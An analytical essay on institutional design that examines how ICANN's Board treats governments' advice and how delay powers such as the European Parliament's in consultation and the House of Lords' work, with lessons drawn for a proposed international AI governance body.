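ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is a private non-profit corporation in California. It decides which top-level endings, such as .com or .africa, internet addresses can have, and it signs contracts with the companies that run most of them. These companies have considerable say over who may register names under their endings. Governments therefore take an interest when someone applies to run an ending named after a region or a river, or one meant for pornography.

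ICANN's Board has sixteen voting directors. A nominating committee proposes eight of them, three industry and technical bodies propose two each, internet users propose one, and ICANN's president holds the last seat. BTW Media's *Sixteen voting directors and the scale of global claims* describes the same sixteen seats in July 2026. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) bar all national government officials from serving as directors.

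Governments sit on the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which has roughly 180 members, mostly states. Its liaison to ICANN's Board may attend meetings, read the papers and speak, but not vote. These arrangements make the GAC one of the closest existing models for universal consultation, with the difference that no government, however powerful, has a vote on the Board.

### The rule, step by step

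Section 12.2 of the bylaws sets out what the Board must do with advice from the GAC on public policy.

1. The Board must take the advice "duly into account", both when it draws up a policy and when it adopts one. This covers all GAC advice, including advice that some governments oppose.
2. If the Board decides to act inconsistently with the advice, it must tell the GAC and give its reasons.
3. If the GAC adopted the advice by "general agreement in the absence of any formal objection", the Board may reject it only by a vote of at least 60 per cent. The bylaws' term for this is *GAC Consensus Advice*, and the GAC must state whether its advice qualifies.
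4. The Board and the GAC must then try in good faith, and without undue delay, to find a mutually acceptable solution.
5. If they fail, the Board may go ahead, but its final decision must explain why it did not follow the advice. Governments keep whatever powers they have under their own laws.

The first two steps amount to a duty to respond and give reasons. The other three steps apply only to consensus advice. The bylaws also require every advisory committee to explain its advice in writing, so the Board can ask what problem the governments want to solve.

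No step has a deadline. The Board must respond in a "timely" manner, but it can delay a decision for a long time without rejecting anything. It prefers to keep that freedom. In 2026 six industry and user groups asked it to decide on their own policy recommendations within six months. The Board refused any fixed limit and offered status reports instead, according to Domain Brief's *Alle GNSO-Gruppen verlangen verbindliche Fristen, das Board lehnt ab*.

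Another clause applies when a Board resolution agrees with consensus advice. The Board must decide whether the advice was a "material factor" and, if it was, say so in the resolution. Few organisations require an executive to record when advice influenced it. However, the Board judges its own motives, and a finding that the advice mattered makes the resolution easier for other groups to challenge, for reasons that go back to the 2016 reform.

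### Counting the votes

People often put the 60 per cent threshold at ten votes, since 60 per cent of the Board's sixteen votes is 9.6. An ordinary majority of the full Board is nine, so the threshold requires one more vote than a majority would.

Even that holds only when every director attends. Under Section 2.1 of the bylaws, a "vote of the Board" counts only the directors present unless the rule in question refers to "all Directors", and the rule on GAC advice does not. The Board can meet with a majority of the directors in office, which is nine when every seat is full.

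| Directors present | Majority of those present | 60 per cent of those present | Two thirds of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 12 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 14 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 15 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 16 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

The 60 per cent rule never adds more than one vote, and with ten directors present it adds none. It matters even less for policies that substantially affect the internet or third parties, because the Board can adopt those only with a majority of *all* directors, which is nine votes when every seat is full. In that case, the 60 per cent rule requires another vote only if all sixteen directors attend.

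A lawyer might argue that "60% of the Board" means the whole Board regardless of attendance. Refusal would then always need ten votes, and an absence would have the same effect as a vote against refusing the governments' advice. Abstentions have that effect on either reading, because a director who is present and abstains still counts in the total. The bylaws also do not specify whether to count a director who is present but barred from voting by a conflict of interest. A drafter copying the rule should settle these questions in the text.

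In the inequality used earlier, the threshold only slightly raises the "votes needed" part of R, the burden of refusing. It could still decide a close vote, and a chair who is unsure of one director may drop a proposal without putting it to a vote. For most decisions, though, the steps around the vote are a greater burden on the Board. It has to announce the disagreement, defend its reasons to governments, negotiate, and explain itself again if the negotiations fail.

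### Stress Test 18

Before 2016, the Board could reject any GAC advice by an ordinary majority, but it already had to give reasons and seek a mutually acceptable solution, whether or not the governments were united.

In August 2014 ICANN proposed raising the threshold for rejecting GAC advice to two thirds of all directors eligible to vote on the matter (*Proposed Bylaws Amendments*, 2014). If no director had a conflict of interest, the Board would have needed eleven votes, however many directors attended. The two-thirds figure came from earlier joint work by the Board and the GAC. It matched the threshold for rejecting policy recommendations from two of ICANN's other bodies, so its supporters could present it as equal treatment.

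CircleID's blog post *Radical Shift of Power Proposed at ICANN* (2014) called the change a "governmental veto" that would turn the GAC from an adviser into the main decision-maker. ALAC, the committee that speaks for individual internet users, objected that it would add to a trend of giving governments more power. CircleID's *DCA Trust Strongly Urges ICANN Not to Adopt Proposed Amendment* (2014) records opposition from DotConnectAfrica, a company with an obvious interest in the matter because its application for .africa had failed after the GAC advised against it.

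The dispute sharpened because the US government was preparing to give up its oversight of ICANN's central technical functions and would not accept other governments taking its place. CCWG-Accountability, a working group from across ICANN's community, was drafting new safeguards and testing them against imagined crises. In the eighteenth, the GAC began adopting advice by majority vote instead of consensus. CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 11* (2016) explains why this worried people. A simple majority of GAC members could change the committee's procedure at any time, and some members had said they wanted to. After such a change, the Board would have had to negotiate over advice that many governments opposed, which would have made it an arbitrator among sovereign states.

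The working group responded by requiring negotiation only for consensus advice. Governments objected to losing the existing requirement for their other advice, and the group went through several drafts looking for something to offer them in return.

- Brazil proposed that the Board should need more than two thirds to reject consensus advice, with each advisory committee free to define consensus for itself. Others thought this strengthened the Board's obligations without guaranteeing that governments would keep seeking agreement.
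- Denmark and other European governments proposed two levels. Rejecting advice with no formal objection would take two thirds of the Board, while advice opposed by only "a very small minority" could fall to an ordinary majority. The duty to negotiate would apply to both.
- A compromise of November 2015 dropped the higher threshold and extended the duty to negotiate to advice with broad support and no "significant objection". It did not win enough support either.

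Denmark and a member of another ICANN group then made a final proposal for two thirds, which also failed to win agreement. In February 2016 the working group settled on 60 per cent. Despite the long argument, the two thresholds differed by only one vote at full attendance, when the Board would need ten votes to reach 60 per cent and eleven to reach two thirds.

In return for the higher threshold, governments accepted a limit on their role in the Empowered Community. The reform created this group of five bodies, including the GAC, which can together challenge some Board decisions and remove directors. Without a limit, governments could have persuaded the Board to do something and then helped to defeat a challenge to it. Under the *GAC carve-out*, the GAC may speak but does not count as a decision-maker when the Community challenges how the Board carried out the GAC's own consensus advice.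 Challenges that normally need support from four of the five bodies then need only three, with no more than one of the others objecting. This gives the Board some reason not to describe advice as a material factor.

| | Before the reform | Since the reform, no formal objection | Since the reform, at least one formal objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board must consider the advice and give reasons for departing from it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
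| Votes to refuse, with 16 directors present | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Board must negotiate | Yes | Yes | No |

The Board now needs one more vote to reject governments' advice when they are united, but it no longer has to negotiate with them when they are divided. That is a poor bargain for a committee that often disagrees, and some participants called the text discriminatory. Others thought the GAC should have had to choose between its special status as an adviser and its place in the Empowered Community. According to a draft circulated within ICANN, the GAC had no consensus for or against the recommendation, which would govern how the Board treated its advice.

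According to a message on one of ICANN's mailing lists, some people feared that the new text would make advice binding if the Board never voted to reject it. The working group replied that the text created no duty to vote on advice or to carry it out. This protects the Board from being bound by accident, but it also means that silence does not count as a refusal and does not start the negotiations.

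### .xxx, .africa and .amazon

Three disputes over domain names show how the Board handled governments' advice before the present rule, and how independent reviewers judged its handling. An applicant who thinks the Board has broken ICANN's bylaws can take the matter to outside arbitrators through the *independent review process*.

The first concerned .xxx, a domain ending for pornography. ICANN rejected ICM Registry's application in 2007, and the company sought review. In 2010 the arbitrators found that the Board had acted inconsistently by reopening its earlier finding that the application qualified. The Board revived the application, but governments still disliked it. According to BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one*, the Board concluded in December 2010 that signing the contract would conflict with three items of GAC advice. It sent the GAC a detailed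 explanation, met it in Brussels and again in San Francisco, and on 18 March 2011 declared that the two sides had found no acceptable solution. It then approved .xxx by nine votes to three, with four abstentions.

Nine of sixteen is 56 per cent, so the Board would have fallen one vote short under today's rule. The comparison is imperfect, because a director who abstained might have voted in favour if the result had depended on it. It is also unclear whether the advice would have counted as consensus advice, since the GAC reported that some members were emphatically opposed while others took no position. Still, this is the best available example of a case where one vote could have mattered.

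A month later, governments gained a stronger rule for ICANN's upcoming large round of new domain endings. In the draft guidebook for applicants, consensus advice against an application created a "strong presumption" that the Board should refuse it. CircleID's *Bringing a Responsible Closure to the gTLD Implement Process* (2011) shows that the draft applied this presumption only if the GAC thoroughly explained its public policy reasons. The version in force when applications opened in 2012 kept the presumption but dropped this condition, and the lack of reasons caused trouble in the next two cases.

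DotConnectAfrica and a South African registry backed by the African Union both applied to run .africa. In April 2013 the GAC issued consensus advice against DotConnectAfrica's application without giving reasons, and in June a committee of the Board accepted the advice. DotConnectAfrica sought independent review, and in July 2015 the arbitrators ruled that ICANN had breached its own rules, partly because the Board should have looked into the matter instead of accepting unexplained advice. They recommended that the application continue. ICANN resumed processing it, but it later failed because it lacked the required support from African governments. The rival registry has run .africa since 2017.

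South American countries that share the Amazon river basin opposed Amazon's application for .amazon. The GAC issued consensus advice against it in July 2013, and the Board's committee accepted that advice in May 2014. In July 2017 arbitrators again found for the applicant. They recommended that the Board promptly re-evaluate the application and judge for itself whether there were sound public policy reasons to refuse it. The Board asked the GAC for such reasons in October 2017, then spent more than a year seeking a settlement between Amazon and the eight countries of the Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization. In May 2019 the Board found Amazon's proposed commitments acceptable and let the application proceed, although governments remained unhappy.

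In both rulings, the arbitrators objected that the Board had treated the governments' advice as a decision. A strong presumption in favor of the advice had encouraged this, since under such a rule the Board seems to need no reasons of its own for accepting it. Neither ruling held that the governments were wrong about the names.

In the earlier account of an executive's choice, the threat of a lawsuit raised R, the cost of refusing. In these cases the applicants sued because the Board had complied, so review by outsiders also raises C, the cost of complying. In the invented example of the AI board that must publish its reasons, refusing the assembly's 90-day notice rule cost 13 and complying cost 12, so the board complied. Suppose a developer could also challenge the rule, with a 5 per cent chance of imposing a loss of 40. Complying would then cost 12 + (0.05 × 40) = 14, more than the 13 for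 refusing, so the board would refuse.

A record of the Board's own reasoning is the best protection against both kinds of lawsuit. ICANN's bylaws now encourage this by requiring advice to come with a rationale and by letting anyone harmed by a decision seek review, even if the Board acted on GAC advice. An advisory committee that has suffered harm can also bring a claim, so the GAC could in principle complain that the Board had skipped the negotiations. In all three of these disputes, though, the claimant was a disappointed applicant.

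CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* points out that applicants have won such cases without ever getting the name they wanted, as happened with .africa. The arbitrators can tell the Board to decide properly, but they do not usually make the decision themselves.

### The auction advice of 2023

The clearest test of the present rule began with the GAC's meeting in Washington in June 2023. When several applicants want the same new domain ending and cannot reach an agreement, ICANN sells it to the highest bidder in an "auction of last resort". Governments thought this unfair to charities and community groups competing against companies. According to the GAC's *ICANN77 Washington D.C. Communiqué* (2023), 73 members attended, and none objected to the text before publication. The GAC advised ICANN to take "steps to avoid the use of auctions of last resort"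 between commercial and non-commercial applicants (quoted in ICANN, 2024). It added that ICANN might explore alternatives, such as drawing lots.

The Board first deferred the advice, then gave notice on 8 June 2024 that it might act inconsistently with it. BTW Media summarises the Board's three reasons: it would be hard to tell commercial from non-commercial applicants by their business plans, drawing lots might be illegal, and ICANN had already adopted a policy that kept the auctions. The GAC asked for an urgent discussion with the whole ICANN community, and held a consultation call with the Board on 3 September.

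These discussions led to a compromise that would let applicants name a replacement ending in advance and switch to it if someone else had applied for their first choice. Fewer applicants would go to auction, though the auctions would stay. The GAC accepted this, and on 26 January 2025 the Board formally rejected the original advice and adopted the compromise. This was more than nineteen months after the Washington meeting and nearly eight months after the Board's notice.

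This case would count as a refusal in an acceptance rate. But it is better evidence of influence than many acceptances, because the Board had published its plan before the talks began and ended up doing something else. The change cannot be attributed to the GAC alone, since others in the community joined the discussion and might have raised the idea anyway. No one yet knows whether replacement endings will help poorer applicants.

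A related decision shows the opposite problem. The same communiqué covered private auctions, in which rival applicants bid among themselves and the losers share the money. The Board later banned these auctions for the next round and cited the GAC's advice as one reason for its concern. But ICANN (2024) traces the Board's doubts to a letter of September 2020, almost three years before the advice. The GAC may have strengthened the case for a ban, but the Board was already leaning towards one.

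The Board and the GAC held a second, shorter consultation in 2024, over advice from a meeting in Kigali that June. Part of the advice concerned a programme to help applicants with little money. In its reply, ICANN (2024) argued that following the advice would increase the risk of conflicts of interest and legal challenges to the evaluation. ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* (2024) records that the GAC confirmed a compromise on 16 October and that the Board adopted its formal response eight days later, about four months after the Kigali meeting.

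Governments have made less use of the rule since then. Domain Brief's *Die Regierungen wollen strengere Regeln gegen Missbrauch, bevor neue Endungen online gehen* reports that the GAC issued no formal consensus advice at its meetings in June and October 2026. In its October communiqué, the GAC did call for new rules against domain name abuse to be in force before the next domain endings go live. Because this was not consensus advice, neither the 60 per cent threshold for rejection nor the duty to negotiate applied. In a letter replying to the GAC after its March meeting, the Board's chair noted eleven "issues of importance" in the GAC's text (Sinha (2026), in *ICANN85 Mumbai GAC Communiqué*). Governments may find it quicker and sufficient to raise issues without formal advice, or they may have been unable to agree on consensus advice.

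### Hidden veto or polite neglect?

People who fear government control of the internet say the GAC effectively has a veto. BTW Media makes the most careful version of this argument. It accepts that the Board can always refuse the GAC's advice in the end, but points to the steps the Board must take first. Staff may redraft a proposal to avoid a clash, and directors may abandon one because they doubt they can find the votes. Neither appears in the record as a rejection or even a disagreement. Governments can also pass national laws that create difficulties for ICANN and its contractors, whatever the Board decides.

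The opposite complaint is that the Board does what it likes, whatever governments say. It approved .xxx, eventually allowed .amazon, and kept its auctions. It can classify advice as "accepted" while making the action depend on further study, or close an item because it has sent a reply. If governments are divided, it does not have to negotiate with them.

The Board has gone ahead against governments' wishes more than once, so they do not have a strict veto. Nor does it simply ignore them, since their opposition held up .amazon for about five years and their auction advice led to an option that the Board had not planned. These cases don't show how often the Board gives way in advance. Disputes reach the record because the Board decided to resist, so a list of disputes will make it look more independent than it is. But when the Board never proposes something that governments dislike, it may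 simply agree with them.

Better records would narrow the disagreement. BTW Media proposes that ICANN publish, for each piece of consensus advice, the Board's first position, the alternatives it considered, the exact vote and what changed during the talks. Outsiders could then compare the Board's first position with its decision, although the records would not reveal its motives.

The cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, but they suggest that the threshold itself has had little effect.

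The auction compromise came out of the negotiations, and nothing in the record suggests that it depended on a tenth vote. Some of the GAC's influence also comes from outside ICANN, because its members can regulate or block domain names in their own countries, and several threatened to block .xxx. A state that neither builds nor hosts frontier AI would have less to threaten an AI body with, so the same clause would probably give that state less influence than it gives governments at ICANN.

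### What one objection can do

A single formal objection prevents advice from counting as consensus advice. If one of the 73 governments in Washington had objected to the text on auctions, an ordinary majority of the Board could have kept the auctions. The Board would still have had to explain its decision to the GAC, but it would not have had to negotiate, and the idea of replacement endings might never have come up.

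Something similar happened with .amazon, under the guidebook's presumption. In April 2013 the GAC could not agree to oppose the application because the United States, the applicant's home country, would not join in. That July the US government announced that it would stay neutral, and the GAC adopted its consensus advice the same month, although the South American governments' case had not changed much since April.

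The condition has a reasonable defence. CCWG-Accountability argued that the Board should negotiate to settle differences between ICANN and governments, not differences among governments. The condition also stops a large bloc from using the GAC to press its own agenda on the Board. Advice that draws no objection from countries with very different interests probably deserves more weight than advice that passed by a few votes.

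But the condition affects what governments ask for. Members who want the stronger protection have to satisfy the most reluctant government, and the easiest way to do that is to ask for less or to be vague. Such bargaining tends to produce wording like the suggestion that ICANN "may" explore drawing lots, though the published record does not show how the GAC arrived at that wording. Vague advice is easier for the Board to accept without changing much. The absence of an objection can also mean that a small delegation had no time to study the subject.

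The condition can be softened. CCWG-Accountability noted that the GAC could change its procedures so that a country may not maintain an objection that no other country joins. At least two countries would then have to object before the advice lost the stronger protection, and the GAC could make this change without amending ICANN's bylaws. The Danish proposal of two levels would have gone further, by keeping the duty to negotiate for advice that only a very small minority opposed. But nobody had defined a very small minority. A number, such as 5 per cent of members, would have avoided arguments about what the phrase meant.

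Whether to require full consensus matters more for an AI body than for ICANN. Governments have no vote on ICANN's Board, so a government that objects in the GAC is not protecting its own vote there. In an AI body where all states are heard in an assembly but only some sit on the board that decides, a capability holder could sit on both. If full consensus were required, it could object in the assembly and so spare the board both the higher threshold for rejecting advice and the negotiations.

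## Giving the consulted body a power to delay

ICANN's Board took more than nineteen months to resolve the governments' advice on auctions, although its bylaws gave the governments no right to delay its decision. A suspensive veto gives the consulted body that right, though the executive can still adopt its own text in the end.

### What a hold is worth

The numbers here are invented. An executive has drafted a rule that is worth 100 to it today and loses 5 for each month that it is not in force. An assembly may hold the rule up for six months. If it does so, the executive eventually gets its own text, but by then the rule is worth only 70. The executive would therefore do at least as well to adopt an amended rule today, provided that the amendments cost it no more than 30. In general:

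**largest concession = executive's loss per month × months of delay**

Delay is the "time lost" part of R, the loss from refusing advice. In the earlier example, the board of the AI body would have lost 12 by accepting a 90-day notice period. With a three-month hold at 5 a month, it would have lost 15 by refusing, enough to change its mind even without publicity or lawsuits.

The executive would concede at most 30, and it will try to settle for much less. This maximum falls as the hold continues. After four months the executive has already lost 20, so it can save only another 10 by giving way. An assembly should therefore state its terms at the start of a hold, when lifting it would save the executive the most.

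| Situation | Executive's loss per month | Longest likely hold | Largest concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 5 | 6 months | 30 |
| Urgent rule | 15 | 6 months | 90 |
| Waiting is cheap | 0.5 | 6 months | 3 |
| Assembly also suffers from delay | 5 | 2 months | 10 |

When a rule is urgent, a suspensive veto comes close to a full veto. A six-month hold defeats a rule that must take effect within three months to be of any use. But urgency also gives the executive a strong reason to look for a way around the hold. If the rule is not urgent, the executive can wait out the six months and concede almost nothing. An executive that proposed a rule only under public pressure may even welcome the delay.

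In the last row, the assembly's members need the rule too. They lose 8 for each month without it, and the concession they want is worth 20 to them. They would lose 24 over a three-month hold, so in advance they could justify a hold of two months at most. The executive need not offer more than 10 to avoid a two-month hold.

The executive may offer nothing and wait out the delay. The assembly then ends up with the original text, so it gains nothing from that hold even if the delay does it no harm. Its main reason to go through with the hold is to make its next threat believable. A body that deals with the same executive every month can build a reputation for carrying out its threats more easily than one that meets it once.

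### The EU consultation procedure

The European Parliament has used delay in this way for decades, although no treaty gives it a suspensive veto. Its power grew out of a gap in the consultation procedure. Kirpsza (2015), in *Skuteczność poprawek Parlamentu Europejskiego w procedurze konsultacji (specjalnej procedurze ustawodawczej)*, an article in Polish on the success of Parliament's amendments, notes that the treaties do not lay down the steps of the procedure. They developed through practice and court rulings:

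1. The Commission sends a proposal to Parliament and to the Council of national ministers.
2. A committee of Parliament drafts a report, and the full Parliament votes on amendments.
3. Parliament adopts its opinion or refers the proposal back to the committee. The treaties set no deadline.
4. The Commission may write Parliament's amendments into its proposal, or leave the text alone and argue for them in its talks with the Council.
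5. The Council adopts the law, by a weighted majority of states or unanimously, depending on the subject. It can change the Commission's text only if all the governments agree.

The delay comes at step 3 and depends on whether the Council must wait. The EU's court has ruled on this twice, with different results.

### The isoglucose judgments

Isoglucose, a sweetener made from cereals, competed with Europe's sugar beet in the 1970s. After the court struck down a levy on it in 1978, the Commission proposed production quotas in March 1979. According to the Penguin Companion to EU's *Isoglucose case*, the Council told Parliament it needed an opinion in April, because the new rules had to start on 1 July. In May Parliament rejected its agriculture committee's report and sent the matter back. Europe then held its first direct elections to Parliament, which would not meet again in full session until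 17 July.

The Council adopted the quotas on 25 June without an opinion from the European Parliament. The preamble to *Council Regulation (EEC) No 1293/79* (1979) cites only "the fact that the European Parliament has been consulted".

Two producers, Roquette Frères and Maizena, asked the court to annul the regulation, and Parliament joined the case on their side. *The EU as an Area of Freedom, Security and…Diplomacy* (2026) sets out the arguments. The Council, supported by the Commission, argued that it only had to give Parliament an opportunity to speak, and that a consultative body could not be allowed to paralyse the procedure. Parliament replied that the Council could have called an extraordinary session and, if even that had failed, adopted a temporary measure.

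On 29 October 1980 the court annulled the regulation. It called consultation "an essential formality, disregard of which means that the measure concerned is void", and held that asking for an opinion was not enough. But the court did not rule that the Council must always wait. The Council had neither requested Parliament's urgent procedure nor asked for an extra session, so the court did not have to decide what would happen if the Council had done both.

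The victory did little for the two companies. Parliament delivered its opinion on 9 February 1981, and the next day the Council brought the quotas back through *Council Regulation (EEC) No 387/81* (1981), with effect from 1 July 1979. It could do this because the court had rejected the companies' complaints about the quotas themselves. The only consequences for the Council of ignoring Parliament were losing the lawsuit and having to reissue the quotas. If a court allows an executive to repair a procedural fault retroactively, the executive has much less reason to avoid the fault.

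The judgments mattered more for later laws. In 1981 Parliament changed its rules so that it could vote on its amendments, ask the Commission whether it accepted them, and put off the final vote if it disliked the answer. The Penguin Companion to EU explains that Parliament did this because the Council would need unanimity to remove any amendment the Commission took over. Parliament therefore used the delay to put pressure on the Commission as well as the Council.

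### When Parliament caused the delay

Case C-65/93 concerned the EU's reduced tariffs for developing countries. The existing rules were due to expire at the end of 1992, so the Council asked Parliament to treat their renewal as urgent. Parliament agreed, but then sent the draft back to committee. In December it broke off its last sitting of the year without voting. The Council adopted the regulation a few days later, and Parliament sued.

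The court ruled against Parliament in March 1995. It found that Parliament had twice failed to give an opinion, partly for reasons unrelated to the proposal, and had breached its duty of "sincere cooperation" with the Council. Parliament therefore could not complain about the lack of an opinion, because it was to blame. The outcome was not obvious beforehand. *The EU as an Area of Freedom, Security and…Diplomacy* points out that the Advocate General, who gives the court an independent opinion before it rules, thought the Council had not shown that the matter was urgent.

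Together, the cases require the Council to wait for Parliament's opinion unless the matter is urgent and Parliament is stalling. This weakens the power to delay where it is most valuable, on laws with a fixed deadline. Parliament adapted by giving better reasons for its delays, such as the need for a public hearing or more information from the Commission.

That July, the court also strengthened Parliament's position in *Parliament v Council*, a case about taxes on lorries. It held that the Council must consult Parliament again if the final text differs substantially from the one Parliament saw, unless Parliament itself wanted the changes. Accepting Parliament's amendments is therefore quicker than making other large changes. However, the court annulled the directive but kept it in effect until the Council replaced it, so the Council again lost little by breaching the rule.

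By then Parliament could bring such cases itself, without waiting for a company to sue. Van Nuffel (1995), in *The Council's Obligation to Consult the European Parliament*, writes that Parliament went to court every time it felt the other institutions had infringed its rights.

### What two studies of delay found

The doctoral thesis *Legislative Package Deals in EU Decision-Making* (Kardasheva, 2009) gives the details behind the study of 925 proposals mentioned earlier. Parliament proposed amendments to 503 of them. Kardasheva divided those amendments into 802 contested issues, such as whether a new agency should report to Parliament, and checked whether the final law met Parliament's demand on each issue at least in part. Purely technical changes did not count as successes. A proposal counted as delayed if the full Parliament sent it back to committee and gave its opinion later.

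Kirpsza used a similar method on 599 laws adopted between May 1999 and June 2009, all of which Parliament had tried to amend. Both studies used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of success while holding the others constant. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20 per cent chance means odds of 0.25.

| | Kardasheva | Kirpsza |
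|---|---|---|
| Proposals or laws that Parliament tried to amend | 503 | 599 |
| Of these, delayed by Parliament | 38 | 37 |
| Contested demands | 802 | 1,196 |
| Demands that succeeded | 208 (25.9%) | 385 (32.2%) |
| Delay multiplies the odds by | 9.9 | 4.6 |
| Commission support multiplies the odds by | 5.5 | 22 |
| A package deal multiplies the odds by | 2.6 | 2.5 |

A demand with a 20 per cent chance of success would have a 71 per cent chance after a delay on Kardasheva's estimate, and 53 per cent on Kirpsza's. The difference between the studies is a reason not to take either number literally. Kardasheva's multiplier for the odds of success rises from 9.9 to 19 under a different statistical treatment of demands that belong to the same proposal. Kirpsza's article prints 2.251 as the multiplier for package deals, but the underlying coefficient gives 2.5. Kirpsza's study is also not an independent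 check on Kardasheva's, because Kardasheva's covers eight of the same ten years.

Even so, both studies contradict the view that Parliament had no power under consultation, unless the Council already wanted everything Parliament won. They also show that Parliament was usually weak, since it delayed few laws and most of its demands failed.

*Commission support* has the largest effect in Kirpsza's study. About 67 per cent of the demands that the Commission supported succeeded, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. The voting rule seems to explain little of this difference. The Council needs unanimity to remove an amendment that the Commission has written into its proposal, but the Commission wrote in only 42 of the 461 demands it supported, and 76 per cent of those succeeded. It merely argued for the other 419, which the Council could have left out by its ordinary majority, and 67 per cent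 of those succeeded. Kirpsza concludes that ministers trust the Commission, with which they work constantly. Another possible explanation is that the Commission supported demands it expected ministers to accept.

A *package deal* is the linkage described earlier, in which Parliament bargains with its power to block another law or the budget. Kirpsza's definition also includes groups of related proposals that the Commission put forward together.

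Urgency helped Parliament only under certain conditions. Kardasheva found no clear effect from a deadline alone, but Parliament did better when the Commission had set the deadline and national leaders had not yet agreed on what they wanted. In those cases, delay multiplied Parliament's odds of success by about 46, compared with 5.5 elsewhere, though an estimate from so few delays is very rough. Kardasheva argues that the Commission took Parliament's side because it wanted to finish its work on time.

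Here the delay hurt the Commission, which then helped persuade the Council. That complicates the simple arithmetic, in which delay hurts the executive that decides. Conceding is also harder when governments have just reached a difficult compromise, because changing one part for Parliament may reopen all of it. A consultative body therefore has a better chance if it starts its hold before the executive's members have agreed with one another.

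Kirpsza also found that Parliament's odds doubled for laws adopted in the last six months before a European election. A new Parliament could reopen the talks, so the Council had a reason to finish them before the election. The Council's voting rule made no clear difference in either study.

### Why the effect of delay may be smaller

In Kardasheva's data, Parliament won 72 per cent of its demands on delayed proposals and 20.5 per cent on the others. Factors other than delay probably explain some of that gap.

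Parliament chose which proposals to delay. Each delay needed the votes of a majority of its members, who had little reason to support one when the Council was in no hurry or had already refused to bargain. The delayed proposals may therefore have been the ones on which Parliament could expect concessions anyway. The regressions control for several measured differences, such as the length of the law and the Commission's view, but not for what a rapporteur had heard privately from a minister. Kirpsza advises Parliament to delay much more often, but it would probably do less well on the laws it had decided not to delay.

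The delays were also not independent of one another. About 70 per cent of the delayed proposals in Kardasheva's study were delayed together with at least one other, and 13 of the 38 were budget proposals under a single rapporteur. If the Council gave way once on a whole batch, that would count as several successes. Kardasheva's model accounts for similarities between demands on the same proposal but not between proposals in the same batch, so the 38 cases are weaker evidence than 38 independent ones would be.

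The gap varies with the type of demand.

| Type of demand | Success with delay | Success without delay |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the policy | 22 of 29 (76%) | 62 of 419 (15%) |
| Budget | 13 of 18 (72%) | 21 of 92 (23%) |
| Fundamental rights | 5 of 7 (71%) | 46 of 66 (70%) |
| Powers of the institutions | 21 of 31 (68%) | 18 of 140 (13%) |

Delay made almost no difference to demands about fundamental rights, although seven cases are too few to prove much. The Commission usually supported these demands and governments gave up little by accepting them, so Parliament could win them without delaying. Delay made a large difference to demands for institutional powers, which is better evidence that it works. Governments had no obvious reason to give Parliament more power, and they seldom did when Parliament didn't delay.

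Delay is also hard to separate from package deals. In 2006 the Commission proposed to let governments move up to 20 per cent of their direct payments to farmers into rural development. Parliament rejected the plan in November by 559 votes to 64, then sent it back to committee. It also froze 20 per cent of the EU's rural development money for 2007. The Council was reluctant to negotiate until Parliament rejected the plan again in February 2007. Within days of that vote, the Council's presidency was looking for a compromise. In March the two sides agreed that only Britain and Portugal could use the scheme, and Parliament released the money.

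Kardasheva reasonably treats this as a success for both delay and linkage, but Parliament could freeze the money only because it shared control of the budget. A body without that power could have bargained only with delay, and nobody knows whether the Council would have negotiated in response.

Parliament may also have toned down its demands during a delay, which would raise its success rate. The average delay lasted five months, and Parliament often used the time for informal talks.

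Any concessions that the Council made early to avoid a delay would have the opposite effect on the comparison, because they would count as successes without a delay.

A better test would use delays that Parliament did not choose, such as votes postponed because of an election or a full calendar. If Parliament also won more on those laws, delay itself would be the likely cause. Kirpsza's result for the months before an election provides some evidence of this kind, but Parliament and the Council both know the election date years ahead and can plan around it.

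### Other powers to hold up or send back

#### The House of Lords

The House of Lords, the unelected upper house of the British Parliament, votes on laws, but the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 reduced its veto over most of them to a power to delay. If the Lords have not passed a money bill, which deals only with taxation or public spending, within a month of receiving it, the bill can become law without them. The elected House of Commons can enact most other public bills without the Lords' consent by passing the same bill in two successive sessions. At least a year must separate the bill's second reading in the Commons in the first session from the day the Commons passes it in the second. Before 1949, the requirement was three sessions and two years.

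The year begins while the bill is still in the Commons, so part of the year has passed before the Lords receive the bill, and they cannot lengthen it by acting slowly. The Acts do not cover bills that start in the Lords, secondary legislation or any bill to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years, so the Lords keep a full veto over these. The last exception prevents a Commons majority from using the procedure to avoid an election.

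By the end of 2025, only seven acts had become law over the Lords' opposition in this way, including the Hunting Act 2004. Most disputes end earlier, often because the government accepts an amendment to save time. But the Lords also often give way, partly because they are unelected, so the small number of such acts does not show which side usually concedes.

#### National parliaments and the yellow card

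National parliaments in the EU have eight weeks to object that a proposed law deals with something better left to the member states. Each parliament has two votes, one per chamber if it has two chambers. If the objections reach a third of all the votes, or a quarter for proposals on police and criminal justice, they trigger a *yellow card*. The Commission must then review the proposal. It may keep, change or withdraw it, but must give reasons.

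Parliaments have reached the threshold three times:

- In 2012 they cast 19 votes, one more than they needed, against a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew it, but denied that the objection was correct and said that the proposal lacked support in Parliament and the Council.
- In 2013 they cast 18 votes, with 14 needed, against a European Public Prosecutor's Office. The Commission kept the proposal, and a group of member states created the office in 2017.
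- In 2016 they cast 22 votes, with 19 needed, against new rules on the pay of workers sent to another member state. Most of the objections came from central and eastern Europe. The Commission kept the proposal, which became law in 2018.

The yellow card is closer to a duty to give reasons than to a suspensive veto. National parliaments can make the Commission review a proposal, but they cannot decide how long the review lasts, and the Commission can finish it while the other institutions continue work on the proposal. Parliaments therefore have little to bargain with. Even the 2012 withdrawal is doubtful evidence of their influence, because the proposal might have failed without their objections.

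#### The IAEA's budget

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civil nuclear power and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A 35-member Board of Governors runs it, and all member states meet once a year in a General Conference. Under the agency's statute, the Board submits the annual budget to the Conference, which may approve it or return it with recommendations. If the Conference returns the budget, the Board must submit new estimates.

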